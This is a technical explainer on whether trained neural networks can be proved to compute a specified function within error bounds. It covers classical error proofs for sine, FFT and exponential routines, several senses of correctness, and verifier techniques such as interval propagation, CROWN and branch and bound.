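# Can a trained neural network be proved to compute a specified function within error bounds?

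## How classical algorithms are proved correct, and what is different about a trained network

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, which states precisely what function the program should compute, which inputs it covers and how much error is allowed. Numerical programs nearly always need an error allowance because computers store most real numbers only approximately. For example, no program returns the exact sine of 0.3, but a program can be proved to return a number that differs from it by at most a stated amount. An error bound is such an amount, proved for every allowed input. Mathematicians have proved error bounds for routines that compute sines, exponentials and Fourier transforms. For neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence, comparable proofs exist only for small networks, narrow regions of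 input or toy tasks. It is an open question whether this gap is temporary or fundamental.

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces proofs about programs to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short program always halts and returns the factorial of its input. Turing split the program into single instructions, proved a lemma about each one, and combined the lemmas into a proof about the whole program. The property he proved is now called functional correctness, meaning that the program implements a given mathematical function.

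### Testing and proof

The usual alternative to proof is testing, which means running the program on selected inputs and checking the answers. A failed test shows that the program is incorrect, but a passed test is evidence about only one input, and it takes judgement to decide how much it indicates about others.

A competition in the summer of 2026 showed that programs can pass a set of accuracy tests and still fail on similar inputs. GPU MODE, a community of programmers who write code for graphics processors, asked for fast programs to compute the QR factorization of a matrix, which splits the matrix into an orthogonal factor and an upper triangular one. The rules set numerical tolerances for the answer. The winning program ran 107 times as fast as the baseline, a standard NVIDIA routine, and all of the top five entries passed every accuracy test. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the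 Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) ran those five on 1,050 further test cases, using the competition's own generator and checker. The winner failed 155 of them, and even the most reliable of the five failed 3. Four of the entries contained special code that detected the kinds of matrix the generator produces. The NVIDIA routine passed all 1,050, which is reassuring but doesn't establish that it is accurate on other inputs. Fountoulakis and colleagues point out that an error bound covers every input that satisfies its assumptions.

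Testing amounts to proof when it covers every possible input. A function of one single-precision number has about four billion possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. In *End-To-End Formal Verification of a Fast and Accurate Floating-Point Approximation*, Faissole, Geneau de Lamarlière and Melquiond (2024) mention this option for an older exponential routine. Double precision, the usual 64-bit format, has about nine quintillion numbers between −π/4 and π/4 alone, and testing them all at a billion per second would take around 290 years.

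### The sine function, in full

A proof covers the same interval in one line. Take the polynomial

p(x) = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120

as an approximation to sin x for |x| ≤ π/4. These are the first three non-zero terms of the Taylor series of the sine. The x⁶ term of that series is zero, so Taylor's theorem gives the difference as a seventh-order remainder: sin x − p(x) = −cos(ξ)·x⁷/5040 for some number ξ between 0 and x. A cosine never exceeds 1 in size, and therefore

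|sin x − p(x)| ≤ |x|⁷/5040 ≤ (π/4)⁷/5040 ≈ 3.66 × 10⁻⁵.

The proof doesn't rely on sample points, so the error can't exceed the bound at some unchecked point between them. The bound is also close to the actual error, which is about 3.63 × 10⁻⁵ at x = π/4.

The argument so far assumes exact arithmetic, but a real program rounds after every operation. The standard model of this rounding is that each addition, multiplication or division returns the exact result times (1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ 2⁻⁵³ in double precision, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Suppose the program computes z = x² and then x·(1 + z·(−1/6 + z/120)). That takes six operations and one stored constant, −1/6, which is itself rounded. No intermediate value exceeds 1 in size, and the later steps do not magnify earlier errors, so the seven roundings together contribute less than 10⁻¹⁵. The model ignores overflow and underflow, but on this interval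 overflow cannot happen and underflow adds far too little error to matter. The complete theorem is that for every double-precision x in the interval, the program returns a number within 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ of sin x. Anyone who needs a smaller error can add terms to the polynomial and repeat the argument.

Commercial sine routines follow the same plan with more terms. Harrison (2000), in *Formal verification of floating point trigonometric functions*, proved the correctness of the sine and cosine algorithms for Intel's Itanium processor. The algorithm first subtracts a multiple of π/2 from the input, leaving a remainder r of size at most about π/4, and then evaluates a series that runs up to r¹⁷. Harrison split the total error into parts, chiefly the errors from the subtraction, the polynomial and rounding, and bounded each separately. If an input lay extremely close to a multiple of π/2, the subtraction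 would cancel almost all its digits and the remainder would be mostly error. Harrison therefore proved that no number in the processor's format below 2⁶⁴ in size comes closer than 113/2⁷⁶ to a non-zero multiple of π/2. Faissole and colleagues report the resulting error bound as 0.574 of the gap between neighbouring machine numbers for inputs below 2⁶³, compared with 0.5 for perfect rounding.

### A larger algorithm and a stranger one

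The sine has one input. The discrete Fourier transform has N of them, and engineers use it constantly to split a signal into its frequencies. It turns a list x(0), …, x(N−1) into the list

y(j) = Σₖ e^(2πijk/N) x(k),

where i is the square root of −1. Direct evaluation takes N² multiplications. The fast Fourier transform takes far fewer, because it writes the N × N table of exponentials as a product of matrices that consist mostly of zeros. When N = 2^M there are M main factors, each of which only adds and subtracts pairs of numbers, with multiplications by complex numbers of absolute value 1 in between.

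Ramos (1971), in *Roundoff Error Analysis of the Fast Fourier Transform*, proved that for N = 2^M the root-mean-square error of the output, divided by the root-mean-square size of the output, is at most

((3 + √2 + 2γ)M − (3 + 2γ))·ε,

up to terms of order ε². Here ε bounds the relative error of a single operation and γ measures the error in the computed sines and cosines. For a list of 1,024 numbers in double precision, with γ = 1, the formula gives less than 7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

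Ramos bounded the new error that each factor of the algorithm introduces, then worked out how the later factors change it. Each factor is in effect a rotation of the data, apart from a known change of scale, so it scales the signal and the accumulated error equally. Relative errors therefore add instead of multiplying, and M contributions give a total proportional to M, the logarithm of N. Later work can use this result without repeating the argument. *Algebraic and FFT-Based Methods for Discrete-Time Matrix Convolutions* (Kordalis and Trevezas, 2026) assumes that the transform's error grows logarithmically and uses this to bound the error of a longer computation made up of forward transforms, matrix products and an inverse transform.

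Such a bound holds only under its assumptions. According to benchFFT's *FFT Accuracy Benchmark Comments*, the logarithmic law fails for some programs because they generate their sines and cosines by a shortcut formula whose own error grows like √N, N or even N². A bound that must hold for every input also overestimates the error for most inputs. In experiments by Ramos, it was roughly 20 times larger than the actual error. *Testing The Sharpness of Known Error Bounds on The Fast Fourier Transform* reports that specially built inputs come close to attaining the best known bound, so it is hard to tighten.

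The exponential function of Faissole and colleagues is a harder test of the method, because its code looks nothing like mathematics. They wrote the function and its proof in Coq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every inference in a formal proof. (AI agents now write many proofs for a similar system, Lean.) For each input x the function returns two numbers, and the theorem is that exp x lies between them whenever x is finite. The computation has three stages:

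- It finds the integer k nearest to 64x/ln 2 and subtracts k·(ln 2)/64 from x, which leaves a remainder t no larger than about 0.0054.
- It approximates exp t by a polynomial of degree five. The error here, rounding included, is at most 11 × 2⁻⁶², or about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁸.
- It multiplies by 2^(k/64), with the help of a table of 64 stored constants, and widens the answer slightly in both directions to absorb the errors.

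To find k, the code adds 1.5 × 2⁵² to a number and immediately subtracts it. The two operations would cancel in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic they round the number to the nearest integer, because floating-point numbers of that size cannot represent fractions. Removing them would leave a function that no longer approximates the exponential even roughly. Faissole and colleagues knew the pair was meant to round, so they proved once that it does and treated it as a single rounding step in the rest of the proof.

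All of these proofs work because the programmer included each step for a purpose that can be written down. For example, one variable holds the remainder after the subtraction, and another holds the exponential of that remainder, each within a stated error bound. These statements are the lemmas. Proving them one at a time and adding up the errors may take months, but it is rarely unclear how to proceed.

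### What a neural network is

A neural network is also a numerical program, with a rather simple form. It passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, and the output of each layer is the input of the next. A typical layer multiplies its input x by a table of constants W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the layer computes max(0, Wx + b). The constants are the network's weights, and a large network has billions of them.

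Networks that process text usually also contain attention layers. For each position in the text, an attention layer averages the information at various positions, in proportions that it computes from the text.

Trained networks are easier to prove things about than ordinary software in one respect. Loops that run for an unpredictable number of rounds often complicate program proofs. Albarghouthi notes that networks have no such loops, because even in those that process a sequence step by step, the length of the input fixes the number of rounds in advance.

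Nor does the format resist proof. Consider a network with one input, two ReLU units and the output

max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x| exactly. If x ≥ 0, the first term equals x and the second is zero. If x is negative, the first term is zero and the second equals −x. The proof is short because someone chose the weights 1 and −1 so that each unit would handle one sign.

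### Where the design goes missing

Practical networks get their weights through training, which starts with random weights, a large set of examples, and a formula, called the loss, that measures how bad the network's outputs on the examples are. A computer calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. People choose the examples, the loss, and the number and type of layers, but they do not choose what any particular weight or unit is for.

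Suppose someone trains a network of a few hundred ReLU units to approximate sin x on [−π/4, π/4]. The specification is as clear as it was for the polynomial. The universal approximation theorem shows that some network of this kind can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but it doesn't bound the error for the particular weights that training produced. Those weights were not derived from a series, so there is no remainder term to bound the error either.

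Anyone with the file of weights can write out a trained network as a finite formula and calculate its output on any input. There is no hidden state or unknown physics, though rounding on real hardware is a complication, as it was for the polynomial. What is missing is a purpose for each weight from which a lemma would follow. The constant 1.5 × 2⁵² in the exponential routine has such a purpose, although it looks at least as arbitrary as a trained weight of 0.5173. The trained weight has its value because, after many small shifts, the loss stopped falling much there. One can still prove something about each unit in Turing's manner without knowing its purpose, for instance that its output stays between 0 and 3, but that doesn't show what the unit contributes to a sine.

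Proving a network correct first requires a specification, which many tasks lack. Albarghouthi calls functional correctness an unrealistic goal in deep learning because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognize a cat or to translate English into Hindi correctly. The lack of a definition, Albarghouthi adds, is why people use networks for such tasks. The argument holds for recognizing cats, but not for computing the sine, adding two integers or finding the largest number in a list. These tasks have a specification and only the design is missing, so they are well suited to testing how much the missing design matters.

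One response is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on a given input) which algorithm it carries out. Training does not have to produce a tidy algorithm, but researchers have found recognizable ones in some small networks. A description of such an algorithm could supply the lemmas that a programmer would otherwise supply. It would have to meet a stricter standard than most explanations, because any part of the computation it leaves out still affects the output, and a proof has to bound that part too.

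## What "computes this function within these error bounds" can mean

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two example networks of the same shape, with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. One of them is tidy:

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂).

The last two terms add up to x₂, and the first term adds the amount by which x₁ exceeds it, so the output is exactly the larger of the two inputs. The other network is opaque:

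0.24·max(0, 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·max(0, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·max(0, 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07.

For the inputs 3 and 2 it returns 3.049, and for 4 and 9 it returns 9.026. So it also seems to compute the maximum, within a small error. But that sentence can mean at least five different things, some of them much weaker than they sound. In the formulas below, f is the network, g is the function it should compute, X is the set of allowed inputs and ε is the allowed error.

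### Worst-case and average error

A bound on the worst-case error is the kind of claim that Harrison proved for Intel's sine routine:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X.

If X consists of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 10, the ReLU units divide this square into a few regions according to which units are on. The opaque network is a linear formula within each region, so its largest error there is easy to find. The largest error over the whole square is 0.853, at the corner (10, 0), where the three units output 3.3, 0 and 10.3 and the network returns 10.853 instead of 10. If X includes all pairs of nonnegative numbers, no error bound holds, because the error when x₂ = 0 grows as about 0.078x₁ + 0.07.

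The average error can be far smaller. It depends on a probability distribution D over the inputs:

E[|f(x) − g(x)|] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

If every point of the square is equally likely, the opaque network's average error is about 0.043, a twentieth of its worst error. Many people report accuracy instead of average error. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, define a version that allows for nearly correct answers. A model is (α, λ)-correct if

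Pr[ℓ(f(x), g(x)) ≤ λ] ≥ α, for x drawn from D,

where ℓ measures how wrong an answer is on a scale from 0 to 1. One of their examples is counting the primes up to a given number below a billion, where a user might accept an answer that is off by a few. With the plain error as ℓ, the opaque network is (0.95, 0.07)-correct on the square.

This definition puts no limit on the errors in the remaining 1 − α of cases. Take g(x) = x for x between 0 and 1, and the network

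f(x) = max(0, x) + M·max(0, x − 0.999).

It is exactly right on 99.9% of the interval but is wrong by M/1000 at x = 1. Since M can be any number, 99.9% accuracy is compatible with a worst-case error of any size.

Training produces milder cases of the same thing. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. The average error was 0.0028, and the worst was 0.19, nearly 70 times as large. They also proved that a learner who has only samples of an unknown ReLU network may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs to guarantee a small error everywhere. Someone who has the weights can use them to prove results such as the figure of 0.853, which no amount of sampling would have proved.

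Any flaw in D also affects the average. Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, warns that designing for the average case can produce solutions that overfit one assumed distribution. The QR programs with special code for the competition's test matrices are an example. If X is finite, D can cover all of it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) bounds the accuracy of a small attention-based network over all 64⁴ of its possible inputs. It also notes that its proofs bound performance on separate parts of that set, so they yield a bound for any other distribution over the same inputs.

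### What random tests establish

In practice nobody knows the accuracy exactly, and people estimate it from tests. Suppose a network is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D. Then the chance that it passes n independent random tests is less than

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

To be 99% confident that a network is right at least 99.9% of the time, we therefore need 4,603 random tests without a failure. A network can pass a smaller batch by luck. If an error above 0.07 counts as a failure, the opaque network fails on about 4% of the square but still passes a batch of 20 random tests 43% of the time.

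The "99% confident" describes the testing procedure. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) interprets such a guarantee, with both figures at 90%, to mean that at least 90 out of 100 runs with fresh random tests would lead to a model that is at least 90% accurate. A user who has run the tests once can't tell whether that run was one of the exceptions.

A good average also doesn't guarantee that any single answer is correct, as Amit and colleagues point out. They propose training models to prove to a separate checking program that each answer is correct. The program rejects a wrong answer with high probability, whichever model produced it. Such a proof can be very useful, but it covers only one output, and the same network may fail to produce an acceptable answer to the next question.

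### Robustness and equivalence

Much of the research on neural network verification concerns local robustness. For a classifier, which picks the label with the highest score, the usual formula is

class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀)) whenever ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r,

where x₀ is a chosen input, such as a particular photograph, and r is a small distance. The correct answer g does not appear anywhere in this formula. A network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust at every point.

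Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give a less trivial example in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier that had a robustness proof. For 87% of the test images, the network provably gave the correct label and kept it under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered images by hand, within that limit, until people read them as a different digit. The network agreed with the people on only 12% of these images. The proof was valid, and the network kept its label as guaranteed, but the correct label had changed.

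A smaller r would have avoided the trouble on those images. But avoiding it in general requires a measure of distance that always puts two pictures of the same thing closer together than two pictures of different things. Tramèr and colleagues prove that such a measure is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because it could be used to give each new picture the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

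The fifth claim compares the network with a reference h, which may be an ordinary program or another network:

‖f(x) − h(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X.

If h is the tidy network, the opaque network is equivalent to it within 0.853 on the square. If h is proved to be within η of g, a network within ε of h is within ε + η of g. A trained network within 0.001 of a verified sine routine would therefore have an error bound for the sine function itself. Without a value for η, equivalence to h does not bound the network's error relative to g. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, note that approximate equivalence need not carry over through a chain of comparisons. If a company replaces its network ten times and each version is within ε of the one before, the last can differ from the original by as much as 10ε.

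### Same function, different algorithm

The tidy network starts from x₂ and adds the excess of x₁. With the inputs' roles swapped it becomes

max(0, x₂ − x₁) + max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₁),

which starts from x₁ and adds the excess of x₂. The outputs are identical for every pair of numbers, but the insides differ. For the inputs 5 and 2, the units of the original network output 3, 2 and 0, and those of the swapped network output 0, 5 and 0. Every theorem about the outputs of one holds for the other, so no such theorem can reveal which of the two algorithms a network uses. The properties that verification researchers study are nearly all of this kind. Albarghouthi describes them as constraints on input and output that leave the internals open.

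However, a network that carries out a correct algorithm exactly does produce correct outputs. Proofs based on mechanistic interpretability rely on this inference, so they need a criterion for when a network carries out an algorithm. The usual one is causal abstraction, under which a network implements an algorithm if the two have "the same counterfactual behavior" (*Causal Abstraction*, 2023). To test this, a researcher matches each variable of the algorithm to some part of the network, changes both in corresponding ways, and compares the outputs. Setting the first unit to zero distinguishes the two maximum networks, because for the inputs 5 and 2 the original then returns 2 while the swapped one still returns 5.

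Often, more than one algorithm passes the causal test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched every subnetwork and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. These subnetworks had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of their units as logic gates. They also tested two different XOR algorithms on the whole network, and both got a perfect score on the causal test.

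In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every network implements every algorithm if the matching between variables and activations can be arbitrarily complicated. In their experiments, language models with random weights got a perfect score for implementing an algorithm that works out which person in a sentence receives something, although such models cannot do that task. The theorem does not apply if only linear matchings are allowed, but any conclusion about what the network implements then depends on the assumption that it stores its information linearly, which may be false.

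This ambiguity matters little for error bounds. A proof needs only one description that fits the network on all of X, plus a bound on whatever the description leaves out, even if many other descriptions would fit equally well. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know why a network gave an answer, or how it will behave on inputs outside X.

### The argument from missing specifications

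All of this assumes that somebody can write down g, which was Albarghouthi's doubt about functional correctness in deep learning. Bollig adds that if we could define when a picture shows a dog, we probably wouldn't need a network to recognise one. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A proof that a network computes a function requires a mathematical statement of that function.
2. For tasks such as recognising a cat or giving good advice, no such statement exists.
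3. Therefore nobody can prove that a network does these tasks correctly.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second needs qualifying, because a definition can be fairly precise without being mathematical. For example, a picture could count as a picture of a cat if at least seven in ten people would call it a cat. Tramèr and colleagues used a 70% rule like this to decide when an altered digit had become a different one. Nobody can prove a theorem with such a definition, because there is no formula for what people would answer. But researchers can show people a few thousand random pictures, compare their answers with the network's, and get a statistical guarantee of the kind described above. So the conclusion holds for worst-case error but fails for accuracy over a distribution that researchers can sample from. Good advice is harder to define this way, since people may disagree about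 it even after they have seen how things turned out.

The set of allowed inputs is often unspecified too. Albarghouthi observes that most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, and that requiring two classifiers to agree on them would be pointless. But a formula that identifies real photographs is no easier to find than one that identifies pictures of cats.

#### Partial specifications

Researchers usually prove something weaker than full correctness. One of Albarghouthi's examples is a network that steers an aircraft away from other aircraft. It scores each possible action and takes the one with the lowest score. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower, the score for doing nothing should be below 1,500. Proving this rules out one kind of false alarm but doesn't cover what happens at close range.

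Another example is a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum, where the predicted state should never have more energy than the current one. This is a global property because it covers every input, but a network can satisfy it without predicting the motion correctly, for example by always predicting a pendulum hanging motionless. Someone has to add conditions to exclude such cases, and there is no general way to know when the list is complete. For this reason, Albarghouthi and others in the field argue that specification is harder than verification.

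#### Reference models

A reference model supplies a complete specification. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) describes the problem of specifying what a network should do as "at most partially solved", and uses an older network as the standard for a newer one. Its applications include networks for sorting particle jets at CERN, which engineers had made smaller by removing weights. The proof shows that the smaller network behaves like the larger one, within some limit. If a large image classifier mistakes certain foxes for cats, a proof may show that its smaller version does the same. A reference model therefore helps a great deal with questions about compression or retraining, but hardly at all with whether either network recognises cats correctly.

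#### Tasks with exact specifications

The second premise does not hold for some tasks. Bollig specifies sorting with a one-line formula that requires the outputs to be in ascending order and to be a rearrangement of the inputs. The formula doesn't describe how to sort. Equations in physics also specify functions indirectly, since the solution is whatever satisfies the equation and the starting conditions. Only experiments can test whether the equation describes a real pendulum. Berner and colleagues list solving such equations numerically among the applications where a small average error isn't good enough.

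A network can be useful even when the function it should compute can be specified exactly. According to Albarghouthi, the aircraft network replaced a very large table of rules because the network was much smaller, and such a table could serve as a complete specification. A network could also help with an equation that is easy to state but slow to solve. Sorting is an exception, since nobody needs a network for it. Bollig remarks that sorting a list and finding a maximum are not typical machine learning tasks, because there is nothing to discover from data.

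One part of a system can have an exact specification while another part has none. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, attached a specially designed attention layer to a language model with seven billion parameters and trained the layer to answer questions of the form "is X an ancestor of Y?" from a list of family statements. The ancestor relation has an exact definition, and two finite checks on the trained weights prove that all 23 layers that learned the task are correct for lists of any length, provided that the family statements contain no cycles. Nine of the proofs also exist in Lean. The theorem takes the language model's reading of each sentence as given, because there is no mathematical definition of what an English sentence means.

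### Five senses of "fundamental"

When people say that the lack of proofs for trained networks is fundamental, they may have any of five limits in mind.

- **No algorithm decides the question.** In this case no program, however slow, could take any network and any property of some given type and always reach the right answer. Bollig proves the opposite for ReLU networks and properties built from linear inequalities, which include the maximum, sorting and robustness. An algorithm can translate the network and the property into one long formula and decide whether the formula is true.
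- **No fast algorithm decides it.** A method exists, but on the hardest cases its running time grows enormously with the size of the network. The opaque network has three units and so at most eight patterns of on and off, whereas 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that establishing equivalence within ε is coNP-complete, which makes a fast general method very unlikely.
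- **No short proof exists.** This limit concerns the length of the proof, however cleverly one searches for it. A false claim of equivalence has a short refutation, namely one input on which the two networks differ too much. A true claim may have no proof of comparable length, and then even a perfect mathematician could not write one down.
- **No specification exists.** There is nothing to prove, however good the methods are. Whether this limit applies depends on the task and not on the network.
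- **The cost is out of reach in practice.** A proof may exist and a method may be able to find it, but only with more computing time or expert labour than anyone can afford. Eleftheriadis and colleagues reported in 2022 that their equivalence checks did not scale to networks of realistic size, even for handwritten digits. Better methods or faster computers can move a limit of this kind.

The limits on algorithms and proof length apply to whole classes of networks, and individual networks in a class can still be easy to verify. Deciding whether two ReLU networks are equivalent within ε is coNP-complete in general, but a few lines of algebra showed exactly how far the opaque network's output differs from the tidy one's.

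## How verifiers bound a network's error without understanding it

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove that a network has a given property. A sound verifier never certifies a property the network lacks, and a complete one always reaches an answer. Verifiers use the network's weights, but they don't require anyone to understand what each weight does.

A sound verifier without access to the network's weights could only run the network on one input after another. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), the number of runs it needs grows, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word texts.

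A network with two units is enough to show how the main methods work:

f(x) = ½·max(0, x) + max(0, x − ½).

The specification is the function x² for x between 0 and 1. The network computes x/2 up to x = ½ and 3x/2 − ½ from there on, so its graph joins three points of the parabola with straight lines. The graph never falls below the parabola, and the worst-case error is 1/16, or 0.0625, at x = ¼ and x = ¾. Suppose someone needs a proof that the error is at most 0.1.

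### The network as a list of constraints

The exact method turns the network into equations and inequalities. Multiplying by weights and adding constants already gives linear equations, so only the ReLU units need attention. Suppose a unit's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. Give the unit a switch s, which must be 0 or 1. Its output y equals max(0, z) exactly when some setting of the switch satisfies

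y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s and y ≤ z − l·(1 − s).

With s = 1 the constraints leave only y = z, and with s = 0 they leave only y = 0.

In the example, x is never negative, so max(0, x) is x and only the other unit needs a switch. A solver looks for values of x and s at which f(x) differs from x² by more than 0.1. With s = 0, x is at most ½ and the difference is x/2 − x². With s = 1, x is at least ½ and the difference is 3x/2 − ½ − x². Both differences stay between 0 and 1/16, so no counterexample exists and the error bound holds.

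This method is sound and complete, but k switches have 2ᵏ possible combinations of settings. Solvers can skip many of them, though not reliably, because the problem is NP-complete. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes exact encoding as too slow for large networks. Practical verifiers therefore start with a method that needs less computation.

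### Interval propagation

Interval propagation sends ranges through the network instead of numbers. If the inputs of a layer lie between l and u, then the values of Wx + b lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. The whole calculation costs little more than running the network a few times.

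For x between 0 and 1, the term ½·max(0, x) lies between 0 and ½. The input of the other unit lies between −½ and ½, so its output also lies between 0 and ½. Adding the ranges puts f(x) between 0 and 1. Since x² also lies between 0 and 1, the intervals prove an error of at most 1. That bound is vacuous (true but uninformative), because a network that always returned 0 would also satisfy it.

The bound is so loose because the intervals don't record that f(x) and x² depend on the same x. They allow f(x) = 1, which happens only at x = 1, to occur together with x² = 0, which happens only at x = 0. The same looseness arises inside networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the example of a layer that computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ from inputs between −1 and 1. If the next layer adds the two results,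 the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4. The looseness compounds with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of the intermediate bounds in networks for handwritten digits, the final bounds shifted by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers and by up to 792 in one with six.

Cutting the domain into pieces helps. On a piece of width w, the largest error that intervals allow pairs the highest value of one function with the lowest value of the other. Both functions increase with x, so those two values belong to opposite ends of the piece. The bound therefore exceeds the true error at one end by at most the change in one function across the piece. Neither function has a slope above 2, so the provable error is at most

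1/16 + 2w.

For this to be at most 0.1, w must be at most 0.01875, so 54 pieces suffice. (A closer count shows that 40 equal pieces are enough.)

With one input, that is trivial. An equally fine grid in ten dimensions has 54¹⁰ cells, about 2 × 10¹⁷, and checking a billion of them per second would take nearly seven years. Even a network that classifies images of single handwritten digits usually has 784 inputs.

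### Linear relaxation

A relaxation, such as an interval, is a simpler set or function that encloses the network's true behaviour. A linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between straight lines, which represent how the output depends on the input.

Take a unit whose input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0. The graph of max(0, z) is flat up to 0 and then rises, so it is convex, and the straight line between its end points (l, 0) and (u, u) lies above it. That line has slope u/(u − l), which gives

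max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

The output is also at least 0 and at least z. These two bounds and the upper line enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the graph. Letting the switch s in the exact constraints take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same triangle. The relaxation is loosest at z = 0, where the upper line is −lu/(u − l) above the true output. If the range of z doesn't include 0, the unit is always on or always off. Such a unit is called stable and needs no relaxation.

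In the example, l = −½ and u = ½, so max(0, x − ½) is at most x/2, and therefore f(x) ≤ x. The specification needs straight lines too. On [0, 1], x² lies below its chord x and above its tangent x − ¼. Subtracting gives

f(x) − x² ≤ x − (x − ¼) = ¼.

The two x terms cancel, which they could not do with intervals.

For the other direction, the widely used method CROWN replaces the triangle's two lower lines with a single line αz. As LeCates and Wu (2026) explain in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. In the example this gives

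f(x) − x² ≥ x/2 + α(x − ½) − x = (α − ½)x − α/2.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right side falls as low as −½. With α = ½, it is −¼ for every x. This gives a proved error of at most ¼ on the whole domain, compared with 1 for intervals. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically, adjusting them gradually in the way that training adjusts a network.

In a deep network, CROWN starts from the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until the bound is a linear function of the original inputs. Before it can do this, it needs the range of every unit's input. LeCates and Wu's program gets rough ranges from intervals and then tightens them with extra CROWN passes, because a narrower range gives a smaller triangle and often makes the unit stable.

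### Branch and bound

A bound of ¼ is still too weak to prove an error bound of 0.1. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and applies the relaxation to each. The obvious split is on the sign of x − ½, since this is the input to the only unstable unit.

If x ≤ ½, the network computes x/2 exactly. On this half, x² lies between its tangent x/2 − 1/16 and its chord x/2, so the difference f(x) − x² lies between 0 and 1/16. If x ≥ ½, the network computes 3x/2 − ½, and x² lies between 3x/2 − 9/16 and 3x/2 − ½, so the difference again lies between 0 and 1/16. Two pieces are therefore enough to prove the exact worst-case error, whereas intervals needed 40 pieces to prove a weaker bound.

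This result is partly luck, because the network touches the parabola at the ends of both pieces, but the advantage over intervals is general. On a piece of width w, the chord and the parallel tangent of x² are w²/4 apart. Once the units are stable, the looseness of the bounds therefore shrinks with the square of the width, while the looseness of interval bounds shrinks only in proportion to the width. Splitting on signs also concentrates the computation where the network bends. Ten inputs with one such bend each would give at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases.

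The general procedure keeps a list of unsolved cases. For each one, the relaxation gives a margin by which the property holds. If the margin is positive, the case is solved. If it is negative, the verifier checks whether the suspected counterexample is real. If it isn't, the verifier picks an unstable unit and splits the case in two. For a property made up of linear inequalities, a case in which every unit's sign is fixed is a linear problem that can be solved exactly, so the procedure is complete.

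Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose output should never fall below −2.5. The first relaxation gives a margin of −2.1, but its counterexample is false. After two rounds of splitting, the verifier has proved two cases, found another false counterexample in a third, and found a real one in a fourth, so the output can fall below −2.5.

Harder properties need more cases. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tree sizes from 163 to 2,535 for five small image classifiers. The margin nearly always improves as the cases get narrower, so the paper's method skips some intermediate cases, which cut the average time by 17% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues instead first examine the cases they judge most likely to contain a counterexample, and report speedups of up to 80 times, mainly on properties that turn out to be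 false. With either method, each additional unstable unit can still double the number of cases.

### What relaxations cannot prove

The bounds are loose partly because of how the network is written, and a different network that computes the same function might be easier to bound. Several theorems show how much changing the network can help.

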